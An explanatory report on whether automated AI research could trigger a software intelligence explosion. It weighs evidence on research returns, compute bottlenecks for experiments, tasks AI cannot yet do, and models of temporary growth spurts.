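Another objection is that researchers should study real research tasks instead. An explosion requires AI that can do the whole job, so it may be more useful to find out which parts AI still can't do and why. Possible barriers include how many examples an AI needs to learn a skill, how well it handles unfamiliar problems, and how well it can keep learning while it works. This is a good reason to study those barriers, but r would still matter once AI had overcome them.

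Researchers have now done studies of two of the proposed kinds, but only with small training runs. Patel and Han separated the effects of data and models and found that data produced the larger gain. Gundlach and colleagues compared old and new networks at several scales.

The NanoGPT speedrun provides a more direct record of effort and progress. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight chips. Because the hardware and the target stay the same, larger training runs cannot explain the gains. The contest records training time rather than the number of arithmetic operations, but *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds that the two have fallen at about the same rate.

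METR (2026) estimates from interviews with two frequent contributors that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,400. At that rate, doubling the speed takes about 1,100 hours. More important for r, the average improvement and the work behind it seem to have stayed about the same since January 2025. If every further 1% took the same amount of work, β would be zero and r would have no upper limit, which is more favourable to an explosion than any estimate in the table.

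METR finds this stability surprising, and it is weak evidence. The data cover little more than a year, and the estimates of working time come from two people's recollections and an AI model's guesses. AI may also have kept the human hours down, since AI agents had made four of the recent contributions by April 2026 (METR, 2026).

METR also gave AI agents the same task in six runs, starting from a record set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did make real improvements, but people became the cheaper option above a certain budget, which was at most a few thousand dollars. In most of the runs, experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost, partly because METR let the agents use the hardware continuously.

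These runs compare agents with people, but they do not vary the compute available to otherwise similar researchers. An experiment that did so would be the most likely to show what would happen to r on fixed hardware. In 2026, Epoch AI still listed the effect of compute shortages on software progress as an open question.

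## Whether a fixed supply of computing power for experiments stops the acceleration

Researchers can rarely tell from theory alone whether a new training method will work. To find out, they train one model with the method and one without it and compare the results, which takes computing power. Experiments already made up most of the cost in METR's tests of AI research agents. Automation could multiply the number of researchers thousands of times, but if the hardware is fixed, they would all have to test their ideas on the same chips.

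AI companies use most of their research compute for work other than training the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that the final training runs of its released models accounted for 9.6% of this. The shares at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest of the spending went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

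That is a lot of experimenting for a few thousand people, but very little for an automated workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's hardware could run about 20 million AI researchers. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) the company can generate in a day by the 500,000 a model produces on a task that takes a human one working day. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction. If experiments had taken all of the other $4.5 billion in 2024 and each had cost 1% as much as the final training runs, OpenAI could have run about 900 of them, or one a year for every 22,000 AI researchers.

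AI researchers could run far more experiments by making them smaller, and think much harder about which ones to run. Sceptics accept this but expect the gains to run out. In their view, once the AI researchers are getting about as much as they can from the hardware, adding more of them helps little, and progress slows because ideas keep getting harder to find.

### A ceiling on the speed of research

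The severity of this bottleneck depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour and a company responds by using 0.7% more compute per researcher, σ is 0.7. Economists call inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

The usual way to put σ into a model of research is the constant-elasticity production function:

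R = [γX^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

R is research effort, X is the compute available for experiments and L is research labour. The weight γ (gamma) reflects how important compute is at present. If we measure X and L relative to today's levels, X, L and R all start at 1.

When σ is below 1, ρ (rho) is negative. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ then shrinks to zero and only the compute term remains. With X still at 1, research effort approaches

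R = γ^(1/ρ)

If the two inputs have equal weights and ρ is −0.4, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.7, research can reach at most 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7, times its current speed, even with an infinite number of researchers.

The σ of 0.7 comes from Oberfield and Raval's study of US manufacturing. Epoch AI used it to argue that a software explosion would fizzle out early. Davidson sets out and disputes this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He had heard that estimates for other parts of the economy put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15. With equal weights, the corresponding ceilings run from about twofold to a hundredfold.

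| σ | ρ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With a million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | None |

At σ = 1 the formula becomes R = X^γ L^(1−γ), and the ceiling disappears. Labour still has diminishing returns, since with equal weights, doubling research effort takes four times the labour. When σ is above 1, labour can eventually take the place of computing power, and research effort then grows almost in proportion to labour.

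The table assumes equal weights, as Davidson does, but companies spend more on compute than on people. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, compared with $2.9 billion on staff and everything else apart from running models for customers. At MiniMax and Z.ai, research compute cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as staff. These figures are only rough guides to γ, because the compute spending includes final training runs and the staff spending includes people who do no research. If γ is two thirds, the ceiling falls from 5.7 to 2.8 when ρ is −0.4, and from 32 to 7.6 when ρ is −0.2.

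Crowding lowers the ceiling further. If λ is 0.6, a 5.7-fold rise in research effort makes discovery only 2.8 times as fast.

### When acceleration turns into slowdown

A ceiling on research effort also changes the condition for an explosion. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu derive the new conditions in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, for AI that can do all the research on fixed hardware:

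- If σ is above 1, the old condition applies and r must exceed 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, r times labour's weight must exceed 1. With equal weights r must be above 2, and if labour's weight is one third, as in Ho and Whitfill's correction, it must be above 3.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as the field advances.

Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible. If it were negative, a human team of constant size would already produce accelerating progress without AI.

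These conditions concern the long run. Even with σ below 1, progress can accelerate for a while, because extra labour is useful until experiments become scarce. Let s be the percentage by which 1% more labour raises research effort. s starts at labour's weight and falls as labour grows. Progress accelerates while r times s is above 1.

With equal weights and r = 3, for example, acceleration ends when s drops to a third. This happens once labour reaches 5.7 times its present level if ρ is −0.4, 32 times if ρ is −0.2 and 1,024 times if ρ is −0.1. Epoch AI had written that a σ of 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, would stop an explosion before efficiency had improved even tenfold. Davidson could not tell where the tenfold figure came from, but this calculation gives a similar result.

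Replacing thousands of people with millions of AI researchers would multiply labour about a thousandfold at once. If ρ were −0.4 or −0.2, the switch alone would take research past the point where acceleration ends. Progress would jump to nearly five times its old speed at −0.4, or about ten times at −0.2, and then slow down. There would be no runaway, but the first year could still bring several years' worth of progress.

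A tight bottleneck would also remove most of the benefit of growing hardware. When σ is below 1 and labour is abundant, research effort eventually grows only as fast as the compute for experiments. Efficiency then grows r times as fast as hardware, without the added multiplier from AI researchers improving their own efficiency. If r is 0.8 and hardware triples every year, efficiency rises 2.4-fold a year instead of 81-fold.

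### Estimating σ from what companies buy

Manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Only DeepMind's records cover the whole period.

Their method relies on prices. A company that wants the most research for its money will spend until the last dollar on compute adds as much as the last dollar on staff. Together with the production function, this implies

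ln(X/L) = σ ln(wage/price of compute) + constant

The slope of the line is σ. If the price of compute halves relative to wages and σ is 0.7, the company uses 1.6 times as much compute per employee, so it spends a smaller share of its budget on compute. If σ is 2.6, it uses six times as much compute per employee, so the share rises.

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. The estimate for σ is therefore high, at 2.58 (standard error 0.34). On this evidence, labour and compute are strong substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion.

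Whitfill and Wu then changed what counts as an input. As frontier models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. Instead of the raw amount of compute, this version of the model uses the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest training runs:

E = xX/T

T is the compute used for frontier training, and x reflects how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If experiments at a thousandth of the frontier scale are good enough, x is 1,000. Because training runs grew quickly, the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even as each calculation got cheaper. Companies still spent a larger share of their money on experiments, as one would expect if staff could not replace experiments. The estimate for σ is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model,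 but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At σ = 0, the inputs are perfect complements, so more researchers without more near-frontier experiments would add nothing.

| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
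| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Relative price predicted from local wages | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

(Standard errors in brackets.)

Something else, such as researchers getting better at using compute, could have raised both wages and compute per employee. To account for this, the estimate in the last row uses only the changes in relative price that local wages for skilled workers can explain.

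Whitfill and Wu consider all these results qualitatively similar to the main ones, but the raw-compute estimate is more fragile than that suggests. A different calculation of compute prices lowers it from above 1 to 0.89, though that is only about one standard error below 1. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would set a ceiling of roughly 325-fold. The estimate from 2020 onwards is also within one standard error of 1.

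### Why the data cannot decide

Which version is right depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with frontier models. Spending data cannot show this because compute prices fell while training runs grew, and companies responded to both. There are also only 27 observations, one per company per year.

Adding the size of training runs to the regression completely changes the estimate of σ, which should not happen if raw compute is the right input. This favours using near-frontier experiments as the input instead.

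However, that result depends on a weak assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much compute companies used for research, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. They took the ratio from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

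The assumption also means that research compute cannot vary once the regression holds training compute constant, so only changes in staff numbers are left to determine σ. Those numbers come from a business database that does not separate researchers from other employees. An estimate near zero therefore mainly means that staff numbers had little connection with relative prices after accounting for training compute. That is much weaker evidence than directly observing companies fail to replace experiments with labour.

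Newer figures suggest that the one-third ratio is too low. The reports on OpenAI gave 2024 costs of $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the company had spread the research cost over several years. Epoch AI assumes it was spread over two years, which puts research spending in 2024 at $2 billion, or two thirds of training spending. Nobody outside the company knows exactly how it separates the two. If "training" means only the final runs of released models, everything else cost about nine times as much as those runs.

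If the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, only the constant in the regression would change, but a ratio that changed over time would affect the estimates of σ. Denain and Wu's figures do not show how the ratio has changed, and they measure money rather than calculations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final training runs, with more failed jobs and idle time, so their share of the computation is probably lower than their share of the cost.

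### Getting more from the same chips

Davidson argues against a tight bottleneck, first by questioning the manufacturing evidence. In the underlying studies, the ratio of labour to capital often varies only about twofold, while an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Nobody has tested the production function over that range. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster, which could matter much more in research than in a factory.

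Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods. Jones suggests this is because businesses eventually find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Human organisations may need years or decades to do this, but Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. If so, σ could be close to 1 almost from the start.

These are good reasons to distrust a figure of 0.7 for AI research, but the problem of extrapolation also applies to high estimates, including the 2.58 from Whitfill and Wu's data.

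Davidson also finds the implied ceilings implausibly low. In a survey, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times faster. If that is right, the improvement would slightly exceed the 5.7-fold ceiling without any superhuman ability. Davidson thinks a ceiling below tenfold is implausible and one below thirtyfold is somewhat implausible, which gives a likely range for ρ of −0.2 to 0.

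This argument depends on guesses about a situation nobody has observed, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could defend a low ceiling. The range for ρ also depends on the equal weights. If compute has a weight of two thirds, a ρ of −0.2 gives a ceiling of 7.6, which is below what Davidson finds plausible. A reader should then either conclude that σ is even closer to 1 or accept a lower ceiling, depending on whether they trust this intuition about speed or the range for ρ.

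With abundant labour, AI researchers could design each experiment more carefully, stop it as soon as it was clearly failing and make every part of the software run faster. They could also concentrate on progress that needs few large experiments, such as better scaffolding around existing models. Davidson argues that the production function treats research as limited by its scarcest input, whereas a company needs only one of these routes to work.

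The need for large experiments is harder to avoid. Researchers already use scaling laws to predict the results of large training runs from small ones, and Chan and colleagues cite this as evidence that small experiments can be informative. But one of their two examples, the 2020 work by Kaplan's group, gave advice on model size that the Chinchilla paper later corrected. Small runs can also miss methods that help only at scale. A better theory of scaling might prevent such mistakes, and AI systems could work on that too.

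### Whether better algorithms make experiments cheaper

The most important argument concerns what happens to experiments as algorithms improve. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, as well as twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs to research then grow together, and the equation for progress becomes

dA/dt = δ A^(1−β) F(AX, AK)^λ = δ A^(1+λ−β) F(X, K)^λ

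Here F is the production function and K is the hardware that runs AI researchers. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever the value of σ, so A can come out of the bracket. The condition for an explosion is again r above 1, even if labour and experiments are perfect complements. The number of experiments would no longer be fixed, so experiments would not be a bottleneck.

For algorithmic progress to make up for a fixed supply of computing power, the same discoveries must reduce the computing power needed for experiments about as fast as they reduce the computing power needed to run AI researchers. This isn't guaranteed, because experiments mostly involve training models, while AI researchers use finished ones. If the computing power needed for experiments falls more slowly, experiments can still hold back the acceleration.

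The argument also fails if researchers must test their ideas on models close to the frontier. Better algorithms let a company train a more capable frontier model on the same chips, so each experiment near that new level takes as much hardware as before. In the formula for E, better algorithms raise the effective compute for experiments and for frontier training by the same factor, which cancels out. Chan and colleagues note that in this version, efficiency gains alone do not remove the bottleneck.

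Davidson replies to the near-frontier version of the objection with evidence from the past ten years. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run considerably fewer near-frontier experiments than it could a decade ago. If these experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and there is little sign that it did.

This is strong evidence against a σ near zero, because then hiring more researchers could not have made up for the missing experiments. It is weaker evidence against a σ of 0.7, because the growing number of researchers could have made up for part of the shortage. Some of the measured progress may also have come from the larger training runs. And Davidson compares training runs with the world's total compute, so the number of experiments at any one leading company could have followed a different trend.

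A company could also keep its frontier model at the same capability level for a while and use every efficiency gain to run more AI researchers and more experiments before attempting a more capable model. This would avoid the bottleneck for a time, but much of what the company learned might not apply to the larger model it eventually wanted to train.

### How much hardware a company could free up

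Even with a fixed stock of chips, a company can give a larger share of them to experiments. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and $2.7 billion on compute for running models. If it had stopped serving customers and used all of that hardware for research, its research compute would have risen by only about two thirds. For OpenAI in 2024, the rise would have been about a third. Cancelling the final training runs would add little, because they are a small part of the total.

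Running AI researchers takes some of the same hardware, so the gain for experiments would be smaller still. A company would also lose the revenue that pays for its chips. Reallocation could therefore raise the ceiling somewhat, but a manyfold increase would require more efficient experiments or new hardware.

Davidson concludes that compute is unlikely to stop an explosion early on but could well stop it after efficiency has improved by a few orders of magnitude. Forethought estimates that the difference between a ρ of −0.2 and a ρ of 0 becomes large only once labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But the gap is already threefold when labour has grown 1,000-fold, and a ρ of −0.2 would then be enough to turn acceleration into slowdown if r were 3. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. A smaller acceleration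 would be more likely.

The evidence was still not much clearer by September 2026. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, call it mixed. Based on the limited data available, they think an explosion is impossible if the compute needed for experiments grows in proportion to frontier training runs, but they say it is unclear whether it does. Some forecasts leave the issue out. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, does not include experimental compute as a separate factor, although the paper acknowledges that it could be a bottleneck.

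Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AIs that do research. Several years of these reports would replace the fixed one-third ratio in Whitfill and Wu's estimates. Finding out whether small experiments can substitute for large ones would still require the direct tests that Ho and Whitfill propose.

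## Research tasks that AI cannot yet do

AI is much better at some parts of AI research than at others. Researchers at OpenAI use agents to write code, monitor training runs and fix broken infrastructure, but the company's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that high-level planning is still a minimal fraction of the agents' output. People set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide what to scale up. Using r = 1 as the threshold for runaway progress means assuming that AI does all of these tasks. If some tasks still need people, those tasks can slow down the rest of the research, even when there is plenty of computing power for experiments.

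### How a slow task holds back a fast one

Suppose that research consists of coding and planning, which take equal effort today. Let C and P be the amounts of coding and planning relative to today's level, and let research effort be

R = 2/(1/C + 1/P)

In the constant-elasticity function, σ now measures how easily one task can make up for another. If σ is 0.5 and AI multiplies the amount of coding by ten while planning stays the same, research speeds up by a factor of only 1.8. Even unlimited coding would only double the speed of research.

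The company can do better by moving its human coders into planning, which doubles the amount of planning.

| Coding, relative to today | Research effort if the coders leave | Research effort if they move to planning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 3.9 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 4 |

The feedback from better AI weakens as coding outgrows planning, as it does when experiments are scarce. An extra 1% of coding raises research effort by 0.5% at the start, but by only 0.09% once coding has grown tenfold and planning hasn't changed.

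The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with slow productivity growth tend to take up a growing share of the economy, which is now called the Baumol effect. OpenAI expects the same effect in its own research, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up more of its researchers' effort and becoming the important bottlenecks.

Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this idea to research in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). If AI takes over a fixed set of tasks and then stops, growth rises for a while but eventually returns to its old rate. If AI takes over a constant percentage of the remaining tasks every year, a fixed number of people can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. With σ at 0.5, each halving of the share of tasks that need people quadruples the ceiling on research effort. Automation at this constant rate can sustain steady exponential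 growth without more researchers, but growth accelerates only if automation speeds up.

### Weak links in the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the slow tasks "weak links". If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of total costs, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of the US economy, so if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2%. At Jones and Tonetti's preferred σ of 0.3, infinite productivity at cognitive work worth a third of GDP would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

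Jones and Tonetti also estimate that 87% of productivity growth in US private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950. Most of the benefit came from using machines for more tasks, because the gains from better machines for the same tasks were soon limited by the weak links. The estimate depends on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks were automated and when, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement".

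In their main simulation, automation speeds up, but economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In a version where the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only once the last weak links are gone. For 75 years, the main simulation looks almost the same whether 3% of tasks always need people or none do. Early data may therefore be of little use for predicting how such a process ends.

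*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI companies to weak links. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) gives the main counterargument: automating the final tasks removes the final bottlenecks, so if full automation is possible, it is hard to see what would prevent explosive growth. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) agrees that growth could accelerate, but only after AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links. For example, computers invert matrices extremely quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert.

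The dates in Jones and Tonetti's simulations don't apply to AI research. Their model automates research at the same pace as the rest of the economy, while AI companies are automating their own work much faster. The model also uses exponents from the whole US economy that imply an r of one third, well below the estimates for software. The weak-link argument still applies, but its strength depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining research tasks.

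### Two conditions for an explosion

Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, works out how quick that has to be in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The paper's model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much AI gets done on those tasks per unit of compute. An AI that does a familiar task better counts as more efficient, because Tadepalli treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within a task. They aren't interchangeable across research as a whole, so a huge number of weak researchers can't replace a great one.

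As algorithms improve, the share of tasks that need people (u) falls and the AI workforce on fixed hardware (N) grows:

u = A^(−μ) and N = N₀A^η

The exponents μ (mu) and η (eta) are the strengths of the two effects. A 1% rise in A cuts the human-only share by μ per cent and enlarges the AI workforce by η per cent. If L is the number of human researchers, research effort can never exceed either of two limits:

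- L/u^(1/(1−σ)), the most that people would allow even with unlimited AI labour
- L + N, the total number of human and AI researchers

To illustrate these limits, the table gives the research effort of a company with 1,000 human researchers, in full-time human equivalents, assuming σ = 0.5.

| Share of tasks AI can do | With 5,000 AI researchers | With 1 million AI researchers | With unlimited AI researchers |
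|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,300 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 90% | 6,000 | 93,000 | 100,000 |
| 99% | 6,000 | 926,000 | 10 million |

Improving AI's efficiency or capability alone does little to speed up research. If AI can do only half the tasks, efficiency gains that let a company run a million AI researchers instead of 5,000 hardly help, because the people doing the other half can't keep up. If the company can run only 5,000 AI researchers, raising the share of tasks they can do from 90% to 99% adds nothing, because the same workforce is spread over more tasks.

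In the long run, research effort grows as fast as the lower limit. The condition for an explosion is the same as before, but it now applies to both limits:

- efficiency returns, λη/β, must exceed 1
- capability returns, λμ/((1−σ)β), must exceed 1

Efficiency returns are the usual r, the number of times the supply of AI researchers doubles when cumulative research doubles. Capability returns are the number of times the human limit doubles for the same increase in research. If efficiency returns were 3 and capability returns 0.8, AI labour would become extremely cheap, but progress would still fizzle out.

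Unlike the standard threshold, these conditions don't require full automation. In the model, people always do some of the work, but an explosion is still possible if their share shrinks fast enough.

### The estimates for each condition

Tadepalli calculates efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, according to a blend of four estimates that gives half the weight to the fall in the price of running models. Staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. The resulting ratio is 1.07, barely above the threshold. The price data alone would give 1.36.

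Capability returns are 3.45. Each doubling of cumulative research cuts the share of tasks that only humans can do by a factor of about 2.5, which raises the human limit 11-fold.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges based on the published evidence.

| | Main estimate | Median of simulations | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
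| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

The capability and efficiency conditions both hold in 49% of the simulations. Only the capability condition holds in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

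The 49% is the share of simulations in which both conditions hold, not the probability of an intelligence explosion. It depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose, and he says such noisy historical data can't support a precise probability. Leaving out experimental compute also biases the model towards an explosion. But the model gives no separate role to AI with better research judgement than any human, and such AI could make an explosion more likely.

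The result that efficiency is the tighter limit is more robust, since it holds in 80% of the simulations. But it depends on the capability estimate, which is based on a much less direct measurement.

### Task length as a measure of capability

Nobody has published a list of all AI research tasks and which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own research and development into 378 categories and rated how automated each is, but it has released only totals. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) that an AI model completes half the time. The time horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days since 2023.

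Turning this trend into a share of tasks takes three steps:

1. Rank research tasks by how long they take a person, and assume that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer.
2. Assume that the share of working hours in tasks longer than T falls in proportion to T^(−k), a pattern called a Pareto tail. Tadepalli estimates k at 1.31, so each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work.
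3. Count only the 46% of growth in time horizons that came from better software, because the model holds hardware fixed.

The estimate of k comes from METR's test tasks. Only 96 of them have suitable human completion times, and only 15 of those take more than four hours. In a true Pareto tail, k would be about the same wherever the tail is assumed to start, but in these data k is 0.52 for tasks longer than one hour, 0.73 for those longer than two and 1.31 for those longer than four.

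The result depends heavily on both this and σ. Tadepalli notes that no estimate of σ exists for AI research and borrows GATE's economy-wide value of 0.61. The table shows capability returns recalculated for different values of k, and for Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3.

| Data behind k | k | Capability returns if σ is 0.61 | Capability returns if σ is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR tasks over 1 hour | 0.52 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
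| METR tasks over 2 hours | 0.73 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| METR tasks over 4 hours | 1.31 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Open-source programming tasks over 4 hours | 1.87 | 4.9 | 2.7 |

Most of these combinations stay above 1, but several are close to or below the main estimate of efficiency returns. In those cases, capability would be the bottleneck.

The sample also has few very long tasks. METR's suite has 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, but only five have measured times, and the longest measured time is 18.5 hours. Research projects that take months don't appear. Leaving out long tasks makes the tail look thinner and k look higher than they are. The open-source data have a similar problem, because the study asked programmers for tasks of at most two hours.

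METR also chose its tasks to test AI, not to represent how researchers spend their time. The tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, need little outside context, and average 3.2 on METR's 16-point messiness scale. If AI improves more slowly on messy work, the time horizon overstates how fast AI is taking over research.

The time a task takes a person is also only a rough guide to its difficulty. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for running models. Choosing a research direction may take an experienced researcher only a few minutes, so it would rank under Tadepalli's method among the first tasks that AI could do.

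Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. The simulations allow for uncertainty in k and σ, but not for the possibility that task length is the wrong measure.

### Growth spurts

AI may also speed up one part of the research enough to start an acceleration that soon ends. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two parts, only one of which AI can improve. If the computing costs of the parts add up, overall efficiency is given by

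1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose the part AI can improve (A₂) uses 80 of every 100 units of compute. If AI makes that part ten times as efficient, the total falls to 28 units, so overall efficiency rises 3.6-fold. Another tenfold improvement lowers the total only to 20.8 units. Overall efficiency cannot rise more than fivefold unless the other part also improves.

Early in this process, nearly every gain leads to better AI, and growth may meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. After the hundredfold improvement, a further 1% gain in A₂ raises overall efficiency by only 0.04%, and the acceleration stalls. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt".

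A spurt of progress can also end because an algorithm reaches its limit. If the low-level code that runs on the chips already uses 50% of their capacity, improving it can at most double efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in reducing the cost of running models, and less with designing new networks. Lower running costs enlarge an AI workforce, so the first effects could be large even if they don't last.

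### Picking the low apples

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain spurts differently. Possible improvements are like apples on a tree, and AI agents are robots that pick quickly but can't reach the top. If q is the share of apples within the robots' reach, the share left on the tree is

q e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1−q) e^(−r_H x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are how quickly each finds apples. People and agents both use up the low apples, but only people can pick the high ones.

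Suppose there are 100 apples and AI agents can reach 40 of them. For a given sum of money, agents find three quarters of the remaining apples they can reach, while people find a quarter of all the remaining apples.

| Money spent | Apples picked by agents alone | Apples picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | 30 | 25 |
| Two units | 37.5 | 44 |
| Three units | 39 | 58 |

AI agents start faster than people, but people soon overtake them. Running an agent twice is worth less than employing a person for twice as long, because the second run looks for the same easy improvements as the first. The best plan is to spend on agents first and switch to people once easy improvements become scarce.

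In this model, a new generation of AI brings a jump in progress, after which people continue to improve the algorithm at the same percentage rate as before. Standard models instead predict a lasting increase in the speed of research. With new AI systems arriving every few months, a series of jumps could look much like a lasting increase, so a smooth trend would not show which prediction is right.

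The evidence up to April 2026 fitted the apple-picking model fairly well. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent spend about two days improving the training of a small language model. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together reduced training time by about 11%. Karpathy called the improvements real but not yet groundbreaking research. In the NanoGPT speedrun, two improvements by AI systems saved about 1.2% and 0.9%, mostly by applying standard programming techniques. A new training method that people invented for the contest saved 21%. METR's later runs on the same contest also fitted the model, since people became cheaper than the agents above a certain budget.

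Cunningham and Shetty estimate that an agent's work on a well-studied algorithm is worth between a week and a month of professional effort. The estimate dates from spring 2026, and agents have become more capable since then.

Improvements to AI can also help it do harder research, which may bring further improvements within reach. This process sustains itself if enough of those improvements are only slightly beyond AI's current ability. In terms of time horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete, each doubling has to lead to more than one doubling in the next generation. If too few improvements are just out of reach, the acceleration could stop until people or more hardware help AI get past the gap, even if many harder improvements remain.

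Cunningham and Shetty describe their model as a proof of concept, and they leave out an effect that helps the agents. A deep human discovery often creates new easy improvements, so people can keep adding to the improvements that agents are able to find.

### Lambert's argument about friction

In Interconnects, Lambert gives three main reasons for expecting AI progress to look more linear than exponential.

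AI agents are good at improving a single metric, such as test loss, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert says that over 90% of the challenge in post-training is getting the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse at other things.

Large numbers of agents are also hard to use well. Copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions, and people have to direct the agents. A researcher can gain a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert compares this to Amdahl's law in computing, which describes the limit on the speed-up from working in parallel. If 5% of a job can't be divided up, 100 workers finish it about 17 times as fast as one, and adding more workers can never make it more than 20 times as fast.

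The last reason is that executives decide who gets computing power and which projects to back, and they are unlikely to give AI models billions of dollars' worth of hardware to use as they like.

OpenAI's experience partly supports this. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 working days of agent time for each day of human work, and more researchers were running four or more agents at once. But Fortune (2026) reports that only a few researchers seemed comfortable using many agents, and that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once.

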